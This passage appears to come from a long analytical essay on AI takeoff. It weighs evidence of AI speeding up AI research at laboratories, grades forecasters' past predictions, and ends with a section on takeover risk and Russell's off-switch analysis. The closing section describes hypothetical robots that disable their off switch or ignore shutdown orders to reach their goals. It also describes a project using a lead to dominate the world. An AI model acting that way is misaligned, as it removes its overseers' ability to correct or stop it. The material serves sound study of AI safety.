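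To find r, one can divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, provided that both have been fairly steady. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that both have tripled every year, which puts r at 1, exactly on the dividing line. They also list other estimates of how fast efficiency has grown. Putting those into the same formula, with research effort still tripling, gives very different futures:

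| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.37 | 3.3 times as long |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, the largest models | 0.83 | 1.15 times as long |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1 | The same |
| 3.5 times | All of development | 1.14 | 92% as long |
| 10 times | All of development | 2.1 | 70% as long |

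The effort figure is also uncertain. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have doubled or tripled each year, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they spend on running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort is more than tripling each year, r is lower than the table suggests. The available data can't show whether r is above or below 1.

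### Chips, ideas and people

The formula assumes that AI researchers who work twice as fast make discoveries twice as fast, but they may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that the number of AI systems doing research could rise 25-fold a year, because the chips available to run them grow about 2.5-fold and each chip can run ten times as many. The world's stock of AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold a year, so each system would have roughly an eighth as much hardware for experiments as a year earlier.

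Some ideas may also help only in very large training runs. Research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that efficiency had improved faster for large models than for small ones. In an extreme case, better methods would make no difference until a company had more chips to use them on. Adding chips requires power stations and permits, and local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

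The best argument on the other side is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train, a laboratory can test twice as many variations on the same chips. Good researchers also waste fewer experiments. One attempt to estimate how far skill can replace chips, based on how laboratories respond to their relative prices, was inconclusive. Computing power will probably limit how fast the loop can run. I am less sure that it stops the loop, because nobody has run an experiment that randomly assigns research teams different amounts of labour and computing power.

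Research can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training a model involves two jobs that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 1 to 0.505, so efficiency has not quite doubled, and further work on the cheaper job can save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". Some improvements also have low limits. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half the chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double it.

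Tasks that only people can do limit the loop in the same way. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. The remaining tenth might be deciding which questions are worth asking, a judgment Brooks would warn against taking for granted.

### What the companies report

In June 2026 Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. These are Anthropic's own figures, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. Thomas Kwa of METR reasons that if engineers spend half their time on other work, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double the number of projects they finish, and so the amount of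 code they write. An eightfold rise therefore means that the other work has become faster too, or that people now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. As an example of the second case, one commenter on Kwa's post said his team tests more product ideas than it used to but finds good ones about as often.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure how much of the company's AI research and development is led by AI. By this measure, Claude "led" under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising. The rise is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean producing a quarter of the progress, since people presumably hand over the easiest work first. These figures are far from enough to establish a crossover, the point at which the machine contributes more to its own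 improvement than everyone else does.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention. A system that needs that much help can still be useful, but it is some way from the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

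Kirgis and colleagues ran something close to the test that Brooks's argument calls for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with an OpenAI model had much the same outcome.

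Two cases are a small sample, and the models are already out of date. Still, neither company chose the questions or marked the answers, so the cases are better evidence about judgment than the index. Bostrom weights research effort by its quality, so agents that do the engineering well but reach conclusions that experts reject would add less to his equation than their output suggests. Anthropic has some contrary evidence from comparing Claude's research decisions with those of its own staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.

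### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. The company said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached this threshold. In September it still reported no sustained twofold acceleration, and by then it had given outsiders access to check.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study so far. A small team spent eleven weeks examining test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks.

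The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

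The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on models that the public has never seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This may explain why Naam, writing in September, saw no sign of acceleration. On Epoch AI's public index, the best score rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to the earlier trend of about 14.

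METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez points out that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers largely have to trust the 80% estimate.

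The staff's own reports are less convincing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These numbers come from informal polls and interviews. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it treated a similar survey as weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. If employees really are 12 times as productive, it is odd that progress has only doubled. Either they are exaggerating, or something else, perhaps computing power, is limiting progress.

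METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks as well. Sam McCandlish, a founder of the company, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much.

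METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic's interests are less clear. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear about rapid progress, but it was also campaigning for the industry to slow down.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how close Anthropic is to Bostrom's crossover. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9. AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, or about 38% of current progress (0.72 ÷ 1.9). METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3, which would make AI's share 18% or 53%. Only the 53% figure is past the crossover. The calculation adds the contributions of people and machines as if they were separate, though neither would get far without the other. It still suggests that Anthropic was probably short of the crossover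 in October, though perhaps not by much.

On 9 November, a document on Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company filing the next day said Anthropic had met it, based on what the company expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

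### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A laboratory could work at twice its old pace forever without causing an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and their test is roughly as follows. On Epoch AI's index, doubling a model's efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is 1, doubling efficiency requires doubling research effort. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must then at least double research effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

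The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. If the older model gave researchers no help and the newer one made them four times as productive, the gain Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, productivity would have risen by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger.

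The technology writer Ramez Naam is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By contrast, 9% is more than half of the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues require. Much of the gap could come from how much one trusts the staff's reports. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If the gain over the same 16 points is 1.4 times, each point adds about 2%, and the loop is seven times too weak, which is within Naam's range.

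The result is just as sensitive in the other direction. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the 9% figure would already exceed. Reports from inside Anthropic also suggest a larger gain per point. If staff really became twice as productive when they moved from Mythos 5 to the newest internal model, that step alone would pass the 15% test unless the new model scored more than about 4.5 points higher. But this again relies on self-reports, and research effort would have risen by less than staff productivity because it includes chips as well as people. Naam's conclusion is reasonable for the data he had in September, but I wouldn't put much weight on anyone's estimate of the exact distance from the threshold.

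Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones, as Benthall also noted, so AI could improve rapidly at tasks whose answers a computer can check while improving slowly wherever good data are lacking. Brooks and LeCun could both accept this outcome with little change to their views. But a system that had become superhuman at AI research might also discover how to learn from little data, and the broad abilities would then improve faster too.

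### The September warning and what followed

Hinton and Bengio wrote the September 2026 warning of an intelligence explosion with OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and others. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports that the warning has more than 20 authors and that, in some of their tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

METR's time horizon for software tasks was at least 16 hours in March 2026. If it doubles every four months, it will reach roughly 1,700 hours by mid-2028, or ten months of full-time work. At the slower average pace since 2019, it will reach roughly 290 hours, or seven weeks. The forecast therefore doesn't require further acceleration, but the trend would have to continue far beyond the tasks that METR can measure, and completing tasks half the time falls short of automating them. Unlike Hinton and Bengio, Pachocki and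 Clark work for companies that would profit if investors believed them, but that doesn't determine whether the argument is sound.

Forecasters have so far tended to underestimate the speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Noahpinion describes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems in about three years. In both fields, he argues, a machine that keeps trying can find many results that people have overlooked. The comparison works well for improvements that a program can test in minutes. It is weaker where testing an idea means training a large model, because checking a proof doesn't require a data centre.

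On 30 November Amodei published a second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that he thinks no present AI could develop the next model by itself, though one might soon be able to. Anthropic said it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. The article objects that nobody outside the company can check when training was originally due to start or whether the company keeps to the 14-day wait. The objection is fair, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence about AI's part in AI research either.

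Outsiders may soon have a little more evidence. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published figures showing how the *perplexity* of its models after initial training had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI asked other companies to publish their figures too and proposed using the measure to pace development.

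Anthropic's 14-day wait would set a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes, but it would still allow up to 26 generations a year.

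## How the four men's predictions have fared

Nobody can yet score predictions about takeoff, because nobody has shown a machine at the level where takeoff would begin. But all four men have also made smaller predictions, and some of those can now be checked. Their records are hard to compare because Brooks published more than forty predictions, most of them dated, and grades them every year, while the other three mostly made remarks in books and interviews.

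### Bostrom and Russell

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that programs for the board game Go had been improving by about one rank a year, and that if this continued, "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017, so Bostrom's date was about seven years too late. Brooks warns against extending trends in this way, but in this case progress was faster than the trend.

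Bostrom's best-known figures are other people's opinions. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 170 who replied gave these median answers:

- a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075;
- after that, a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years and 75% within thirty.

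No such machine had appeared by the end of 2022, but that hardly counts against people who gave it one chance in ten. The other dates are still to come. The answers about speed give Bostrom little support, since the respondents thought a takeoff of under two years unlikely. He wrote in the book that he considered a takeoff that fast more likely than they did.

Russell's timelines have shortened considerably. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls telling a meeting at Davos in 2015 that superintelligent AI would probably arrive in his children's lifetime. He took this to mean about eighty years and called it more conservative than the typical researcher's view. By 2026 he was predicting AGI in one to four years. The two estimates are for somewhat different machines, and he had good reason to change his mind after seeing what LLMs could do. Still, if the new estimate is right, the old one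 was probably far too long. His best forecast so far is a narrower one from 2020, that researchers would work out language within the decade.

### LeCun's table

LeCun's best-known failed prediction dates from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he argued that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and that machines lacked this background knowledge. His example was that when someone pushes a table, an object resting on it moves too, which is obvious to anyone. LeCun believed that no text explains this, so no model trained on text would ever learn it, not even a "GPT-5000".

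LLMs were answering such questions correctly by 2023. LeCun could object that his example was by then in their training text, but they also handle variations, such as a vase on a rug that somebody drags across the floor. He seems to have overlooked how much people imply when they write. Someone who writes about spilling coffee on a train assumes that the cup was moving with the train, and a system that has to predict millions of such sentences can learn the pattern.

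LeCun's claims about physical skills have held up better. In the same interview, he said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a car could not learn to drive itself properly from millions of hours of simulated practice. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him making a similar complaint in 2024, that no machine can learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher in one shot, as a ten-year-old can. Two years later, that is still true of robots in ordinary homes.

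LeCun's claim that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence may never get a proper test, because developers now train their leading models on pictures and sound as well. If one of those models reached human level, that would not disprove his claim.

LeCun has been less definite about dates. In October 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. The early end of that range is not far from the late end of Russell's. The two men disagree much more about what kind of machine will reach human-level AI than about when it will happen.

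### Brooks's list

On 1 January 2018, Brooks posted predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robots, and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Each prediction has one or more of these labels:

- **NET** (no earlier than) means that the thing will not happen before the given year.
- **BY** means that it will have happened by the given year.
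- **NIML** (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050.

Brooks dated his predictions by how far a technology had already developed. He considered it a long way off if nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory or if only prototypes existed. If a version was already in wide use and only gradual improvement remained, he thought it might come fairly soon, though people can still be slow to adopt it. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet, IPv6, in 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. At the end of 2017, it carried between 2% and 20% of most kinds of traffic. Brooks admitted that, by his own rule, everyone would have been using it by about 2010.

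In the same post, Brooks made an undated prediction that bears more directly on the dispute. He wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things, and that progress would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning systems that each do one job. Within five years the public could use a single program that translated, wrote code and explained chemistry. The prediction was probably his worst, though it still describes robots fairly well.

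In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. In July, he judged the outcomes of seven more before their dates arrived, leaving 19 open (Brooks 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

His predictions about robots look sound. He said that nobody would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home before 2026, and by July nobody had. He complains that the homes in company videos are film sets with wide walkways and no people. He also said that no robot would carry parcels from the van to inside the front door before 2028. Today's food-delivery robots are far from doing this, since each trip needs someone to load the robot, a customer to unload it and a remote operator in case of trouble.

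Brooks says he did not foresee anything close to the number of flights SpaceX's Falcon 9 has made. The rocket had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times by January 2026, which he calculates as growth of 38% a year for eight years. He had counted reusable rockets among the easier technologies because engineers had decades of experience to build on. Complex hardware can evidently spread quickly when a company already knows how to build it and is its own biggest customer.

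### Who is driving the Waymo?

The hardest prediction to score concerns taxis. In 2018 Brooks said that no major American city would have driverless taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He doesn't count it as a miss, because people help the cars in several ways:

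- Customer agents talk to passengers who report a problem.
- Remote staff advise a car that is confused, for instance by telling it to ignore a traffic light that has lost power.
- Gig workers use an app called Honk to find stuck cars and do small jobs, such as shutting a door that a passenger left open, for around $20.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut showed how much the cars relied on this help. Waymo said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm what to do, and so many requests came in at once that replies were slow and stopped cars added to the traffic jams.

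Waymo disputes Brooks's description. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, 2026) that the software always controls the car, and that the staff only choose among several possible paths. "A human cannot tele-operate a Waymo vehicle," he said. Both accounts can be true, since choosing a path is not driving, but a car that needs a person to choose is less independent than what the industry was promising in 2018. Brooks reports a belief that cars need this help every few miles, but the companies don't publish the figure.

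Brooks has been inconsistent in the standard he applies. He also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and in July he relaxed that prediction so that services with remote helpers would count. He will almost certainly be right anyway, since Waymo began 2026 in five cities and planned to reach ten by the end of the year. But under the same relaxed rule, his 2032 prediction looks clearly wrong. His best remaining defence is the word "arbitrary" in that prediction. In August, he described a ride on which the car would not take him to his own house, even after more than 20 minutes on the line to customer support.

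### Dates that are hard to miss

A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. If robots that care for old people arrive in 2060, "NET 2028" will have been correct, but "NET 2058" would also have been correct and much more informative. Brooks knows this, and expects to mark his dates for people on Mars as "not wrong" because he wrote NET, though he now thinks they were wildly optimistic. He also predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, and he calls the prediction both solid and probably "wildly optimistic".

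Only five of the fourteen rows in Brooks's AI table have a BY date, meaning a date by which he expects something to happen, and three of those are about what academics and journalists would say about deep learning. Most of the predictions in the table would therefore be hard to prove too optimistic, although that is the error he most often admits to.

The NET dates were still informative in 2018, because other people were promising much more. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars, most of them by executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He was clearly a better guide than the people selling the cars, but they were easy to outperform, and the comparison doesn't show how he would do against a careful forecaster with no financial interest in the cars.

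Brooks also claims a success that depends on what "beyond" means. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. He counts LLMs, whose key paper appeared in 2017, as that next big thing. He got the timing right, but LLMs are deep learning, and Brooks explains in his January review that they use the same kind of network with many more layers.

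A reader whom Brooks addressed as Yann had raised this problem under the original post. He wrote that deep learning was "simply not going away", and compared it to heat engines in general, which outlasted the steam engine. Brooks replied that he had only meant that the hype would move on to a new "poster child". LLMs fit that reading well. The stricter reading requires something other than deep learning to take over by 2027, which Brooks no longer seems to expect. He has since predicted that no clear winner will emerge before 2036 among the possible replacements for today's artificial neurons.

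### What other forecasters got wrong

Most other forecasters were also too cautious about software. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Some of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys panels of AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of predicting world events).

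| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
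| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. He says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The biggest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of lesser open problems by October. If researchers can be that wrong about mathematics, their median date for human-level AI doesn't deserve much trust either.

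Not everyone underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a different survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Accuracy therefore depends a good deal on which forecasters are surveyed, and Todd's "almost everyone" is a little strong.

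Some forecasters expected faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then becoming superintelligent within a single year. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it described. The project had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90% of that pace, which is close for a scenario that many readers considered wild.

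LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have also revised their views, and by the spring of 2026 expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier.

Economic effects have been slower to appear. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in employment or national income by now, and there hasn't been one. An older Open Philanthropy analysis similarly found that people on the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but somewhat overestimated economic indicators.

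### Why this says little about takeoff

The accuracy of the four men's predictions has depended largely on the kind of work. On software and mathematics, Bostrom and Russell's general expectation that machines would overtake people sooner than sceptics thought has held up better, though progress was faster than Bostrom predicted in his one clear forecast. Brooks and LeCun both underestimated what a machine could learn from text. On physical work, Brooks and LeCun have been right for years, and Brooks has been right in detail. Robots and self-driving cars have spread about as slowly as Brooks expected, but chatbots spread very quickly.

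None of this tests Good's argument. Brooks came closest to a direct prediction in the MIT Technology Review version of his 2017 essay, where he put the Singularity among "things that are not going to happen". He gave no date, so no annual review can confirm it.

The grading of *AI 2027* has the same limit. It projects that if progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff will run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. But this projection assumes the takeoff will happen and only changes its timing. The results for 2025 can show that the scenario's dates were wrong, but not whether the takeoff will happen.

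Even perfect short-term forecasts would leave the question open. In the worked example on Bostrom's equation, a machine whose recalcitrance stays constant reaches 1.28 times its starting intelligence after three months, while one whose recalcitrance halves each time its intelligence doubles reaches 1.33 times. A forecast of either figure would be within 4% of the other. Yet the second machine reaches a thousand times its starting intelligence within a year, while the first takes about seven years.

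## Whether smarter machines would be dangerous

Even if a takeoff happened, people would be in danger only if the machine did something they didn't want and they couldn't stop it. Bostrom worries that a fast takeoff could leave everyone outside a single laboratory unable to stop the machine. Russell's worry doesn't depend on speed. Brooks and LeCun think a machine would have no wish to harm people unless somebody managed to give it one.

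### One project ahead of everyone

Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. A project that used such a lead to shut out its rivals could form a *singleton*, a single authority with no competitor anywhere. If a takeoff lasted days, the first project would probably finish before the next one began, but if it took decades, rivals would have time to copy, buy or steal what the leader knew. Bostrom thinks the leader will probably gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", because progress would speed up after the crossover.

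A worked example using his equation shows when that would be true. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one five weeks behind the other. If recalcitrance stays constant, the leader is always about 10% ahead. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, the leader starts 10% ahead, is twice as capable as its rival after eleven months, and is eleven times as capable a month later. A short lead can also be decisive under ordinary exponential growth if the doublings come quickly enough. With one doubling a week, a project five weeks ahead is 32 times as capable as its rival.

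Many people find this picture unrealistic. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarizes their objection that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and that weaker rivals would form coalitions against it. He disagrees, but he argues by analogy with historical cases and calls this at best one argument among many. Nobody knows how large a lead would have to be to be decisive, and a machine eleven times better at research would not necessarily be eleven times better at winning a war.

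### Why a clever machine might want the wrong thing

A decisive advantage would be alarming no matter who held it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* outlines the book's central argument, which uses three claims to conclude that human extinction is a plausible default outcome. One is that a superintelligence could bring everything on Earth, including people, under its control, and the other two concern its goals.

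In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) defended the *orthogonality thesis* with some caveats. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which will not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

Brooks claims that a machine clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the harm. Russell argues that it might understand the harm and still not care. If the best way to reach a goal harms people, whoever set the goal left out something people value, and the machine has no reason to take it into account. This seems right, because a machine could understand why people object to a harm without objecting to it itself.

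But Bostrom's thesis concerns only which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. An LLM gets its knowledge and much of its behaviour from the same human writing, so its goals may not vary as freely as the thesis allows. This is only partly reassuring, because a lot of human writing involves ambition and revenge.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. MIRI imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would do better if it had more computers, if it were cleverer, and if nobody could switch it off or change its goal, so it has a reason to seek all of these. MIRI allows an exception for a machine that trusts somebody else to improve its goals, but doubts that a superhuman machine would trust people that much.

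Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, tests the theory against several difficulties, including how messy human motives are. People rarely pursue one goal without limit. A machine with many modest goals, or one that stopped when a job was good enough, would have less reason to seize every computer on Earth. It might still have some reason to avoid being interrupted before it finished.

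### Gorillas and coffee

In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls his general worry about smarter machines the *gorilla problem*. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to people, and gorillas now survive only as far as people allow. This happened over millions of years and without anyone having to hate gorillas, so the problem doesn't require malice or a fast takeoff.

Unlike gorillas, who didn't design us and couldn't choose what we want, we can choose a machine's goals. Russell thinks we will go wrong in choosing them. In what he calls the *standard model* of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. We can't list everything we care about, so the objective will be incomplete, and a more capable machine will do more damage in pursuing it. He says social-media algorithms, which companies built to maximise clicks, have already learnt to manipulate what users want.

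Russell's best-known example is a robot that fetches coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, nothing else matters to it, and there is a 1% chance that a person nearby will switch it off first. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.99 and disabling it has an expected value of 1, so the robot disables the switch.

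Engineers could add a penalty of 0.02 for touching the switch. Disabling it would then be worth 0.98, so the robot would leave it alone. But if the chance of a shutdown rose to 5%, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 0.95, and the robot would again disable it. A safeguard can work, but engineers have to make it strong enough for situations they may not have foreseen.

### The off-switch game

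Russell's proposed remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote, analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and let her decide.

Suppose that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. She knows which, but the robot doesn't.

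| The robot's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If the action is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | +10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

The robot does best by letting her decide, because she stops only the bad action. Its gain from doing so is 8 − 4 = 4, which gives it a reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses what is best for her, the robot never loses by deferring, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

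The result depends on several conditions:

- **The robot has to be unsure.** If it is certain the action is good, it expects 10 whether it acts or asks, so it has no positive reason to keep the switch.
- **The person has to choose well.** Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Letting her decide is then worth 8 − 12e, which is less than 4 if she is wrong more than a third of the time. If the robot is 99% sure the action is good, it stops deferring once her error rate passes about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.
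- **Asking has to be cheap.** If waiting for an answer costs more than 4, the robot should act at once.
- **The robot must have no better way to learn.** If it could find out what she wants by some other route, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

The robot's estimate of its own uncertainty also has to be right. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a programming error gives the robot a wrong model of what people value in 5% of cases, and the robot doesn't account for the possibility of such errors. In those cases it ignores an order to shut down, causing a loss of 50 units of value. This lowers the expected value of using the robot by 2.5 units, enough to make it worse than having no robot.

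Perhaps the most serious limit is that a superintelligence would know things its overseers don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, again with Russell as a co-author, give an example about deleting files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the deletion code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

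| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

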